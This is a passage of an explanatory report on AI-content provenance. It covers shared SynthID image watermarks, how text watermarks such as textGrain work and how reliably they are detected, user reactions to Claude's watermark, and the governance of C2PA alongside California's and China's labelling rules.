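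Google's public detector reads OpenAI's marks, while OpenAI's public tool reports only its own. This could mean either that the partners share a decoder and OpenAI's tool ignores other companies' payloads, or that each partner has a separate key and decoder and Google can use them all. If the decoder is shared, OpenAI could probably extend its tool to Google's images by changing a setting, provided its agreement with Google allows it. Otherwise, Google would first have to give OpenAI access to another decoder.

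Sharing one decoder can also reduce false positives. If a platform checks a million unmarked pictures a day, a single decoder covering Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 1,000 false reports. Four separate decoders, each with the same rate and independent errors, would produce about 4,000.

### One ChatGPT picture in two companies' tools

When it launched in May 2026, OpenAI's public verification tool recognised only OpenAI's images, even though Google's images carried a watermark from the same family. OpenAI said it would support checks across companies in the following months, but in early December it still described the tool as being for its own content.

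Suppose ChatGPT made the newspaper editor's picture of the flooded airport. The original file contains both signed metadata and a SynthID watermark, and if the editor has that file, OpenAI's verification page should find both. Since July, software has been able to run the same check through a programming interface, which returns a separate result for each signal. In a sample response in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, the metadata result lists OpenAI as the signer, "gpt-image" as the model and the time of generation. The SynthID result shows whether the tool found a watermark, but may leave the model and time blank.

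Google's Gemini app can also read the signed metadata and show which company signed it, according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. The editor can therefore trace the picture to OpenAI through either company if they have the original file.

A screenshot removes the metadata, but OpenAI's page should still find the watermark. So should Google's SynthID Detector, a website that Google opened to everyone on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). The detector covers Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026). ElevenLabs is not among the companies named, although *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) listed it as a partner in July. The editor also has to choose the right Google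 tool. *Google SynthID* (Google DeepMind) describes the checks in Gemini, Search and Chrome as checks for Google's own AI, so they may not identify a ChatGPT screenshot.

If Gemini made the picture instead, Google's detector should recognise a screenshot of it, but OpenAI's page would report no OpenAI signal. Given the original file, OpenAI's interface would still return "not detected", because it counts only OpenAI's metadata as a detection. A separate field in the response can name Google as the signer, but a program that reads only the main result would miss it.

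### What rivals gain from Google's watermark, and what they risk

A dominant supplier can get companies to coordinate quickly. Less than five months after OpenAI adopted SynthID, one public website could check for marks from four companies, without those companies first agreeing on a standard in a committee. Smaller companies could also avoid the cost of developing a watermark. For example, Gowal and colleagues collected 10,000 human ratings for each method they compared, just to check whether people could see the marks. A company with its own system also has to keep detecting every version it has used. But how much a small company would save depends on Google's price, and most of the partners named so far are large.

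Each partner depends on Google in return. Nobody can change the mark in a picture already in circulation, so a partner that switched to another watermark would still need a SynthID decoder for its old pictures. If Google held the only decoder, the partner would still depend on Google. OpenAI accepted SynthID for images and audio but developed its own watermark for text, partly to have more control over how it works.

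Google also decides who can use its detector and how. In May, heise online reported that Google was closing an earlier verification portal and that users would need a Google account. In October, Google opened the new website but barred bulk queries, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). Google deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a "media signature" for 24 hours. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reports that Google has offered selected companies, including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva, a preview of an API for larger-scale checks. A social network that competes with Google would therefore need Google's permission to scan its users' uploads for the shared watermark.

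OpenAI also limits use of its free checks. It offers higher limits only for work such as fact-checking, research and regulatory oversight, and excludes commercial fraud prevention. Apple had said that its devices would be able to recognise AI-generated images, but WinFuture's *iOS-Fotos* (2026) pointed out that in November the iPhone had no function for reading the SynthID marks it was adding.

Companies that use the same watermarking technology can also share its weaknesses. The EBU (2026), an alliance of public-service broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a Google AI image when someone had photographed it on a screen. It also noted that people had published tools that they claimed could remove SynthID marks. If such a tool works on Google's images, it may well work on OpenAI's. Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that releasing several similar watermarking models can help attackers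 transfer a method from one to another. Customers of the service can also compare pictures before and after marking, which makes attacks easier to design. Google can update its decoder to resist a new attack, but it can't strengthen the marks in billions of existing pictures.

Separate watermarks would limit how many companies' marks a single successful attack could defeat. But they would not necessarily be safer, since a small company's mark might be much easier to remove than SynthID.

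### Companies that kept their own watermarks

Meta has the resources to develop its own watermarks and has not adopted SynthID. Its Content Seal marks material from Meta's AI tools, and in summer 2026 Meta released a public scanner for images, video and audio. In July, Reuters found that the scanner missed some of Meta's AI-generated images after they were cropped, according to the EBU. Meta replied that the scanner was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal. The Reuters test can't show whether SynthID would have done better on the same pictures.

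ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, launched a similar checker for its own tools. An editor checking a picture for all these companies' watermarks now needs to use at least three websites.

| Public tool | Watermarks it covers | Media |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA, Kakao; Apple to follow | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI | Images, audio |
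| Meta's scanner | Meta | Images, video, audio |
| TikTok's checker | ByteDance | Images, video |

The February 2027 deadline applies to Meta's detector but not to ByteDance's, because only Meta has signed the transparency code.

### One browser extension for two watermarks

Adobe and Digimarc's signpost test shows how companies could connect their detectors without adopting a rival's watermark. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the picture carries a signpost made with TrustMark, Adobe's open-source watermark, and a second mark, from Adobe or Digimarc, that contains an identifier for the picture.

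Once the browser extension has used the signpost to find the right reader, it uses the identifier to look up signed metadata that the file may have lost. The user gets the full record of the picture's origin rather than just a yes or no. The companies tested this with Adobe's and Digimarc's extensions.

The demonstration showed that the steps work together, but the Content Authenticity Initiative gives no error rates. The two companies involved have customers who mostly want others to recognise their work. These customers have no reason to remove a signpost, unlike someone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as a photograph.

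In Google's comparison, two versions of TrustMark detected about 66% and 79% of marked pictures after common edits, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. After edits that changed the picture's geometry, such as rotation, detection fell to about 38% and 41%. If those results hold for the version in the demonstration, the extension would often miss the signpost, even when the other watermark had survived.

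## Text watermarks and the cost of marking before competitors do

Several companies share Google's watermark for images, but each major company marks text with its own key, and often with its own method. Anthropic uses a version of Google's text method, while OpenAI has its own, called textGrain. OpenAI's leaders feared that marking text would lose them customers to a rival that left its output unmarked. Since August 2026 there has been some evidence on whether customers do switch for this reason.

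### How a key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and software picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines which is picked. With a watermark, the software computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words, so anyone with the key can recompute it later.

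The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, recounts devising a method of this kind at OpenAI in 2022. Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, give the rule. For each candidate word v, with probability p, the key produces a number r between 0 and 1, and the software picks the word with the largest value of

r^(1/p).

Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and the number 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and the number 0.7. Their scores are about 0.31 and 0.41, so the model writes "grey". Over many sentences, the model still picks "overcast" 60% of the time. If the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.01, the same two numbers would give scores of about 0.50 and almost zero, so a word that is nearly certain stays nearly certain. The detector adds up −log(1 − r) over the passage. The total tends to be higher in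 marked text because the rule favours words with a high r.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which draws candidates from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament among them, using the key to score each match. In textGrain, the key selects one of several adjusted sets of probabilities, which average out to the original set, and the model makes a fresh random choice from the selected set. Some other methods make a secret list of words more likely at each step, which does change what the model tends to write.

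### Why short passages give weak evidence

A coin-flip version of a watermark shows how much text a detector needs. Suppose a key labels every possible next word heads or tails, depending on the words before it. When two words are equally good, the software picks the one labeled heads. In this example, only one word in five offers such a choice. The other four have no alternative and are heads half the time by chance. The detector doesn't have the prompt or the model's probabilities, so it can't tell which words were choices and has to count heads over the whole passage.

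An unmarked passage of 200 tokens has about 100 heads. A marked one has about 120, because all 40 free tokens are heads and so are about half of the 160 forced ones. To keep false positives below 1%, the detector must flag only passages with at least 117 heads, which catches 71% of marked passages.

| Length in tokens | Expected heads, unmarked | Expected heads, marked | Heads needed for a positive | Marked passages caught |
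|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 34 | 13% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 117 | 71% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 224 | 97% |

The surplus of heads grows in proportion to the length of the passage, but chance variation grows only with the square root of the length.

OpenAI's own test results were close to these figures. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that at a 1% false-positive target, textGrain's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where word choice is more limited. In the coin-flip example, if only one token in 20 is free, the detector catches about 5% of marked 200-token passages.

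Editing spoils a larger share of a watermark's checks than the share of words changed. If each label depends on the three preceding words, changing one word also spoils the checks on the next three. Changing a quarter of the words at random therefore leaves 0.75^4, or about 32%, of the checks intact. This may partly explain why OpenAI's detection rate fell to 17% when a quarter of the words changed.

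The transparency code accounts for the problem with short text by exempting passages under 200 tokens, as the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes. According to OpenAI, it also exempts code snippets.

### Does marking make the writing worse?

Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) argues that a watermark must lower the quality of the text, at least slightly, because it chooses words for a purpose other than quality. Aaronson replies that even without a watermark, a model's answer is one random draw from a vast number of about equally good ones, so a key can steer the draw without an ordinary user noticing. That reply works for methods that preserve the model's probabilities, but the objection has more force against methods that favour a list of words.

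Google served a watermarked model to part of Gemini's traffic, and Dathathri and colleagues compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. Across nearly 20 million responses, they found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either. OpenAI reports that introducing a watermark in ChatGPT changed neither thumbs-down rates nor other product measures.

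Ratings are a coarse measure, but with so many responses they would have shown a large loss of quality. However, these experiments tested only the quality of the answers. A user might be satisfied with every answer and still cancel after learning that other people can trace the text to a chatbot.

### The watermark that OpenAI didn't release

After Aaronson devised the watermarking method, his colleague Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it. By Aaronson's account, OpenAI's leaders decided against using it mainly because customers might dislike it and leave for a model without a watermark.

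Willison (2024), a software developer and blogger, quotes an August 2024 Wall Street Journal report on internal OpenAI documents about whether to release a text watermark for ChatGPT. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69% believed that cheating detection would lead to false accusations, while nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't. The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* reports that by August 2024 the system had been ready for about a year and the company was divided over releasing it. BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* describes two other concerns, that people could get around the watermark and that it might affect non-English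 writers.

The two surveys suggest that marking text mostly benefits the public, while the provider loses business, as in the shared-benefit model described earlier. Willison concluded that if only one company marked its text, it would put itself at a disadvantage and still fail to stop a determined cheat, who could use another company's model.

The figure of nearly 30% is weak evidence of how many customers would leave. People answering a hypothetical question don't have to act on their answers, and "use less" could mean anything from asking a few fewer questions a week to cancelling a subscription. The question was also about a case where a rival left its text unmarked, so the result doesn't measure what users would do if every company marked its text.

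### What happened when Anthropic went first

Anthropic announced on 11 August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text (Lawson 2026, *Claude AI Watermark*). The mark applies worldwide. OpenAI didn't announce its own rollout until 5 October, so for eight weeks a Claude user who objected could switch to ChatGPT to avoid the mark. This was close to the situation in OpenAI's survey question, but with Anthropic as the company at risk of losing users.

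Business Insider found dozens of people who posted on X that they had cancelled Claude subscriptions over the watermark, and it interviewed four. According to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), some of them shared cancellation confirmations, and one had given up a plan that starts at $100 a month. Anthropic replied that it had seen no broader cancellation trend. *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?*, by the market-research firm MIDiA Research, notes that a free tool for stripping Claude's watermark appeared within 24 hours.

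People objected to the watermarks for different reasons. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* pointed to press offices that use Claude only to tidy or translate what a person wrote, and whose releases might then carry an AI mark. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks most of the anger comes from hostility to Anthropic, a mistaken belief that marking degrades the text, and a wish to pass off AI writing as one's own. Some customers also objected on principle to any change to the output that wasn't made for their benefit. Lawson's newsletter readers were split when polled, but their opinions may not predict whether they would cancel, since people often keep paying for products they dislike.

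| Evidence | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 survey: nearly 30% would use ChatGPT less | Stated intention | Hypothetical, and "less" is vague |
| Dozens of posts about cancelling Claude | Reported behaviour | No total to compare them with |
| Anthropic: no broader cancellation trend | Company's summary of behaviour | No published rate; the company has an interest in reassuring people |
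| Ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses | Measured reaction to answers | Doesn't measure whether people leave |

Together, these make a mass departure unlikely. If around 30% of subscribers had left, Anthropic could hardly have denied a trend. A loss of 1% or 2% is harder to rule out, since it could look like ordinary cancellations. Early on, customers could also keep using older Claude models without the watermark, so some of the effect may have come later.

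Google started watermarking Gemini's text in 2024, well before Anthropic, and Mowshowitz observes that nobody became angry with Google about it. The reactions may have differed because fewer users knew about Google's watermark. If so, a company loses more customers from publicity about a watermark than from the watermark itself.

A better test would compare cancellation rates before and after marking, in places with the mark and places without it. Anthropic can't make that comparison because it introduced the mark everywhere. OpenAI can compare the EU with other regions, but Claude and Gemini already marked text there, so the comparison would measure the cost of following competitors rather than the cost of going first.

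### Marking only where the law applies

Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. It is still evaluating other approaches. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes a phased approach. OpenAI marks text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex only for eligible users in the EU, and business customers anywhere can turn on the watermark for text they generate through its programming interface.

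This largely lets OpenAI escape the problem outside Europe. A Canadian who dislikes watermarks has no reason to leave ChatGPT, and a Canadian Claude user who dislikes Claude's can switch to it. Mowshowitz predicted in August that switching to ChatGPT wouldn't help because OpenAI would have watermarks too, but that has proved true only in the EU. If Anthropic loses customers in other regions, it has a reason to copy OpenAI as soon as it can reliably tell where its users are.

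The limit matters to people checking text even inside Europe, because text generated elsewhere easily reaches them. Suppose the newspaper editor finds a suspicious article on a French website. If someone in Toronto wrote it with ChatGPT, OpenAI's detector will find nothing, even if it works perfectly, whereas the article should carry a mark if the same person used a new Claude model.

It is less clear whether EU-only marking satisfies the AI Act. Raschka, a machine-learning writer, asked why Anthropic couldn't mark text only for EU users. Someone replied that the Act covers Anthropic because it offers Claude on the EU market and people may use Claude's output there. That explains why a foreign company has to comply, but it doesn't settle whether the company must mark an answer written for someone in Toronto. If regulators decided that the duty depends on where people use the text, OpenAI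 would have to mark far more than it does now.

### Self-interest and the legal duty

Sceptics of voluntary measures argue that companies watermark only when it serves their own interests. OpenAI's history supports them. It had a working method for text years before it released one, and in July 2025 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) described the signed metadata on ChatGPT's images as trivial to remove. Google seems to be a counterexample because it marked Gemini's text with no legal duty to do so, but marking puts little business at risk if hardly anyone can use the mark to catch a company's customers. Google restricted its detector so heavily that, according to Aaronson, academics who wanted to know whether students were using AI got little benefit.

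A law changes what is in a company's interest. It adds a possible fine, and it also makes rivals mark their text, which removes the main reason OpenAI's users gave for using ChatGPT less. Aaronson calls this a collective-action problem. He had hoped California would solve it, but the state's mandate left out text, and he now credits the EU.

The timing supports this reply. Anthropic and OpenAI both give the AI Act as their reason for marking text. OpenAI held back an earlier watermark for years, then released one about two months after the duty took effect. But the companies' new interest in marking text extends only as far as the duty. OpenAI limited its watermark to the EU, and neither company has opened its text detector to the public.

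### Who may use a text detector

The transparency code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts because the results are easy to misread. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens, 100 of which are watermarked ChatGPT text. With a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, the detector correctly flags 95 essays and wrongly flags nine of the 900 human ones. In OpenAI's test of the 24 official EU languages, detection ranged from 69% in Spanish to 42% in Romanian before OpenAI strengthened the watermark for languages where detection was weaker. At the Romanian rate, the detector would flag 42 essays correctly and nine wrongly, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. A teacher may be less likely than an expert to allow for this. OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web because of the risk of such errors.

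The restriction affects text more than images. If the editor can't use the watermark detector, they can't fall back on signed metadata, because text pasted into a message or a web page has none.

Each provider also decides whom to admit. Media organisations are eligible for Anthropic's programme, while OpenAI accepts research, academic and similar institutions that study text provenance, and excludes other applications. The editor could therefore qualify for Claude's detector but not for ChatGPT's. One detector can't replace the other, because they use different keys. OpenAI plans to publish textGrain as open-source software, but outsiders would still need the secret key to find the marks.

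The February 2027 deadline could therefore produce connected text detectors that very few people can use. Twenty providers might answer queries in the same format but still each require a separate application. They could fix this by agreeing on one list of approved organisations or letting a consortium check each applicant once, but an editor would still need approval before checking any text.

Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, question whether full secrecy is necessary. They found in experiments that an attacker can already remove a text watermark by having another model rephrase the passage. A public detector helped with removal only when the attacker wanted to change very little, but it did make forgery possible. They propose that a provider mark text with two keys and publish a detector for one, so that any platform could build that detector into its own checks. The provider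 would keep the other key secret and use it to recognise forgeries, because a forger with access only to the public detector will strengthen only the part of the watermark it detects.

The drawback is a weaker public test. In the coin-flip example, if half the free choices follow each key, the public detector needs about 800 tokens to catch 71% of marked passages, while the full detector needs only 200. Many essays and news articles are long enough for the public test, but most social-media posts are not.

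## Who writes the format: C2PA, California law and China's national standard

Watermark detectors are hard to make work together because each test depends on a secret. Signed metadata avoids this problem because anyone can check a signature with a public key. But companies still have to write their records in the same format and agree on whose signatures to trust, and whoever decides the format and the trusted signers has power over everyone who uses the format. In the United States and Europe, the industry body C2PA has largely made both decisions, and California's laws now rely on industry standards of this kind. China's government issued its own format and made it compulsory.

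A common format saves platforms a lot of work. If 20 providers each had their own format, five platforms that wanted to read them all would have to build 100 readers between them. With one format, they would need only five. False positives also don't accumulate, because a valid signature, unlike a watermark match, practically never appears by chance.

### What a C2PA record contains

An honest C2PA record, or manifest, for a picture from an image generator names the software that created the file and includes a source type that means a trained model produced the content (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*). The source type comes from IPTC, which lists Meta, Apple, Pinterest and Google among the companies that use it.

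C2PA presents the hash in the record as protection against tampering, but ordinary recompression also breaks the link between the record and the file. C2PA therefore allows a looser link, either a watermark or a fingerprint calculated from what the picture looks like. Software can use either one to find a copy of the record stored elsewhere. Fingerprints are less secure than hashes because an attacker can make a different picture with a matching fingerprint.

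### Whose signatures count

Anyone, including a forger, can create a key and sign a record, so checking software needs a list of signers to trust. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, C2PA's list names certification authorities, the organisations that issue signing certificates to approved products. When photo-editing software signs a file, the checking software traces its certificate back to an authority on the list. A second list covers the services that confirm when a product signed a file.

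C2PA introduced its official list in January 2024, but acknowledges in a white paper (C2PA, 2025) that the list was unofficial and internally maintained until the organisation set up its conformance programme. Any certification authority that meets the programme's requirements can now join. This answers part of Fritz's objection that Adobe's list of "known certificates" made the system opaque.

To join the programme, a software developer signs a legal agreement with C2PA and supplies diagrams and documentation, as the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains. C2PA publishes a list of the products it approves. Until the end of 2025, developers could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join an interim list, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*. Stricter certificate rules for approved products began in 2026.

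C2PA's conformance programme started with fairly light checks. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) reports that C2PA planned four levels of assurance but began with two, and that applicants would at first vouch for their own infrastructure and face independent checks later.

### Votes, patents and costs

C2PA's *Membership* page listed 11 steering committee members in late November 2026: Adobe, Amazon, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, the advertising group Publicis, Sony, TikTok and Truepic, which makes image-authentication software. TikTok joined in July (C2PA, 2026). The committee's powers come from a membership agreement set out in the *Background and Membership Agreement Package Instructions* (2025) of the Joint Development Foundation, C2PA's legal home.

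| Membership level | Members | Annual fee | Votes in working groups | Votes on final approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 11 | $35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| General | 37 | $5,000 | Yes | No |
| Contributor | Several hundred | None | No | No |

Members first try to reach consensus. If they can't, a decision needs 75% of the active voting members, which is nine votes if all 11 on the steering committee are active. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which offer generative AI, have six votes between them. They can't pass a decision alone, but any three of them can block one. The committee also decides who may join C2PA, and members need permission to disclose unpublished drafts, so outsiders can't easily find out what the committee rejected or why.

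Patents could give a member a more direct advantage. An earlier version of the agreement, also from the Joint Development Foundation, required working-group members to license their essential patents free of charge, but let them exclude a patent by giving notice before final approval. A company could have excluded a patent and then charged everyone who followed the standard. But the chair had to publish the notices, so the other members could have removed the patented method from the draft.

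Small firms can use the specification and join C2PA as contributors for free, but approval and certificates are likely to cost them more. Certificates have no single price because developers can buy them from more than one authority. DigiCert (2026), which sells them, compares conformance to product certification and warns that running a signing service involves much more than adding software. A large company can spread the cost of that work over millions of users, while a start-up may have only a few thousand. DigiCert, which profits from demand for certificates, is also a general member of C2PA and can vote in the working groups it joins.

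Detailed records of origin also raise a privacy objection. A record may include the time of creation and a unique identifier, which a provider could match with its own logs to find the user. If a user includes a name, nobody can remove it from copies already in circulation. C2PA's design limits this risk because the certificate identifies the product that signed the file, not the person using it, but this protects an anonymous photographer only if the record's other fields can't be used to identify them.

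C2PA describes its conformance programme as transparent and unbiased, and its charter commits it to openness, balance and fair consideration of objections. The free specification and the public list of approved products support that description. The voting rules and the secrecy of drafts are evidence that a few large companies control C2PA. Proving standards capture would also require evidence that those companies have used their control against rivals, which the voting rules and secrecy don't provide.

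Approval by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would give national standards bodies a say in the format, but ISO hasn't yet approved C2PA's specification. *Authenticity of information*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists the text as a committee draft dated January 2025. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* page shows the next stage, a draft international standard out for comment and a vote. ASIS&T, a professional association, voted no, but its reviewer considered the technical details fine and mainly asked ISO to check the references, according to its *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*.

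### How California gives an industry format legal force

California's SB 942, passed in 2024, requires AI providers to mark images, video and audio. It was due to take effect in January 2026, but a second law, AB 853, delayed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Two more laws, SB 1000 and AB 2713, amended the rules on 30 September 2026.

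California's SB 1000 took effect immediately (CalMatters, 2026). To the extent technically feasible, a provider must put a hidden record in each item that gives the provider's name, the system and version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The record must be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards". The provider must also offer the public a free tool that detects the provider's marks, or direct users to another company's tool that does.

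SB 942 originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold, so a start-up with a public image generator now has the same basic duties as Google. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a single breach lasting a year could cost about $1.8 million. That is trivial for Google but could close the start-up. Small providers will be helped by being able to use another company's checking tool, as long as they can find one that reads their marks.

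From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect records of origin in the content they distribute, show users whether AI generated or substantially altered an item, and let them inspect the details. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) gives the final wording of these duties. Platforms also must not knowingly strip the records, to the extent that keeping them is technically feasible. The rules cover social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. Rules for makers of cameras and other recording devices take effect on 1 January 2028.

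TechInformed points out that SB 942 doesn't name C2PA. AB 2713 limits the platforms' duties to data that follows "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". This phrase gives legal force to a private standard. If C2PA's committee approves a new field and companies widely adopt it, platforms may have to read that field without legislators voting on it. This lets the law keep up with the technology, but it also lets companies bound by the law change what it requires.

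SB 1000 doesn't define an "established standards-setting body". C2PA probably qualifies, and an ISO standard would remove most of the doubt. IPTC's unsigned source-type field appears to meet the test too, so platforms may have to read more than one format. Someone could even argue that China's national standard counts.

California's rules for providers and platforms were not clearly compatible at first. The bill's author warned in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) that providers could use formats that platforms had no duty to read. TechInformed, however, describes the 2024 law as already requiring providers to follow widely accepted standards. SB 1000 makes that duty more explicit.

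A gap remains for watermarks. Suppose someone posts the ChatGPT picture of the flooded airport from the earlier examples on a large social network. If the file still has its C2PA record, the network will have to read it and tell users that AI generated the picture. If the person posts a screenshot, only the SynthID watermark remains, and the network can probably ignore it because SynthID is Google's technology, not a standards body's specification.

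The law also requires the provider's hidden record to be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, where feasible. Metadata alone is neither, so a provider would be safer using both metadata and a watermark, as the EU's transparency code expects for most media. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the EU working group on marking called the two sets of rules aligned. But California has no equivalent to the EU code's deadline for connecting watermark detectors.

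### China's compulsory format

China's labelling rules, which consist of government measures and a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on 1 September 2025. According to HSF Kramer's *China Releases Laws to Mandate Labelling of AIGC* (2025), regulators published both about six months earlier, along with a guide to the codes that identify providers. The newsletter ocpl, in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, calls GB 45438-2025 the country's first mandatory national standard on AI. The standard sets out how to embed metadata in different file types and specifies dimensions for visible labels.

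China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in a translation published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, require the hidden label to identify the content as AI-generated, give the provider's name or code, and include a reference number for the item. They encourage watermarks but don't require them. When the measures appeared, IPTC noted that it was unclear which identifiers companies should use and that there was no worldwide system for numbering individual items.

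Platforms in China must check content for the hidden label and sort it into three classes, according to Inside Privacy. If a platform finds the label, it must tell users that the item is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares the item AI-generated, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform finds other evidence of AI, it marks the item as suspected of being AI-generated. In each case, the platform also adds its own metadata, including the item's class and details such as the platform's name or a content number.

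This means a picture that has lost its original label may get a new one. If a Chinese platform flags the flooded-airport screenshot as suspicious, the next platform can read the first one's metadata instead of starting again. But mistakes can spread in the same way. If a platform checked a million genuine photographs a day using a forensic detector with a 1% false-positive rate, it would label 10,000 of them as suspected, and those labels could follow the photographs to other sites.

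| | C2PA under California's rules | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the format | C2PA's steering committee | The government |
| Media covered | Images, video and audio | Text, images, video and audio |
| Signature | An approved product signs the record | Not among the fields that the measures list |
| If a platform finds no record | No duty to look for other evidence | Must consider declarations and other evidence |

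A company can't avoid the Chinese system by declining to join a standards body, and it can't veto the format. That solves the problem of getting competitors to agree, but gives the state control over what the label contains. A provider code and a reference number could help the authorities trace an item to the user who generated it, if the provider keeps the necessary logs. Unless a provider adds a signature, anyone who can edit the metadata can forge the label.

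There is little evidence on compliance. When the rules began, WeChat, a messaging service with more than 1.4 billion monthly users, told creators to declare any AI-generated content they posted (SiliconANGLE, 2025). This instruction doesn't show how many creators obeyed, how many files carry a correct hidden label, or how often platforms miss one.

### Whether platforms keep the records

In February 2026, C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of its standard. This count doesn't measure how many records reach the public, because a platform may delete a record on upload or keep it without showing it to users. Few independent measurements of this exist. An auditor could make them by uploading the same signed files to every large platform, noting which platforms display the files' origin, and checking whether the downloaded copies still have a valid record.

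The audit would have to check whether a record is valid as well as present. Social networks usually compress pictures, after which the hash in the record no longer matches the picture, even if the platform copies the whole record into the new file. The platform can fix this by adding a signed entry for the compression, but then it needs an approved product and a certificate. California only forbids platforms from knowingly stripping records, so a platform could argue that it complies by keeping a record whose hash doesn't match.

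### A valid record on an AI-generated image

Even if every platform kept every record, a record could omit the use of AI. Suppose the newspaper editor receives the flooded-airport picture with a valid C2PA record that lists an edit in a photo program but no use of AI. The picture also carries an image generator's watermark. A program that reads only the record will label the picture as human-edited, while a watermark detector will report AI. Nemecek and colleagues call this an "Integrity Clash" and showed how easily it can happen.

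The researchers generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, a model that anyone can download, and added Meta's Pixel Seal watermark. They then signed copies with two records. One identified the image as AI-generated. The other listed only an edit by "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the source type. The second record was valid because C2PA's specification doesn't require signers to disclose the use of AI, so the researchers didn't have to break any cryptography.

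They uploaded an image to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking site. The site identified the image as AI-generated when it carried the honest record, but as human-edited when it carried the misleading one. It also displayed a warning that it didn't recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made their own certificate. They argue that someone could avoid this warning by opening a watermarked AI image in an approved program such as Photoshop, making a small edit and exporting it. That is plausible, since the program would truthfully record its own edit but would have no record of where the image came from. However, the researchers tested only their own certificate.

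The researchers' remedy is a joint check that reads the record and the watermark together. It raises an alarm if a valid record doesn't mention AI but the detector recovers at least three-quarters of the watermark's 256 bits. They tested it on 3,500 images, which were seven versions of the original 500:

- no watermark and no record;
- a watermark but no record;
- a watermark and an honest record;
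- a watermark and a misleading record;
- three more sets with a misleading record, after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot.

The joint check classified all 3,500 correctly. Even in the worst case, the detector recovered about 90% of the bits. An unmarked image should match about 128 of the 256 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8 if the bits behave like coin flips. The threshold of 192 is eight standard deviations above 128, so a false alarm by chance is extremely unlikely.

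But this was an easy test. The researchers used one strong watermark, knew which detector to run, and made only mild edits. They also left out genuine photographs with valid records and no watermark, which an editor would not want the check to flag. If an edit destroys the watermark, the joint check finds nothing wrong, and the misleading record is the only evidence left. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than the clash.

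An alarm also doesn't prove that a picture is fake or that anyone lied. Apple's iOS 27.2 adds SynthID to some photographs that users edit with AI, so a real photograph of the airport could carry both a genuine camera record and an AI watermark. When the two clash, the editor should ask how the picture was made.

Nemecek and colleagues describe the gap between the two systems as organisational, not technical. They suggest that C2PA could require software to check for existing watermarks before it signs a file. That is simple for one known watermark, but a photo program would need access to every major provider's detectors and would have to query them whenever a user exported a picture. Google, Meta and OpenAI control some of the most important detectors and sit on C2PA's steering committee, so they would be voting on whether to open their own detectors to competitors' software.

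## Open-weight models whose users can leave the mark out

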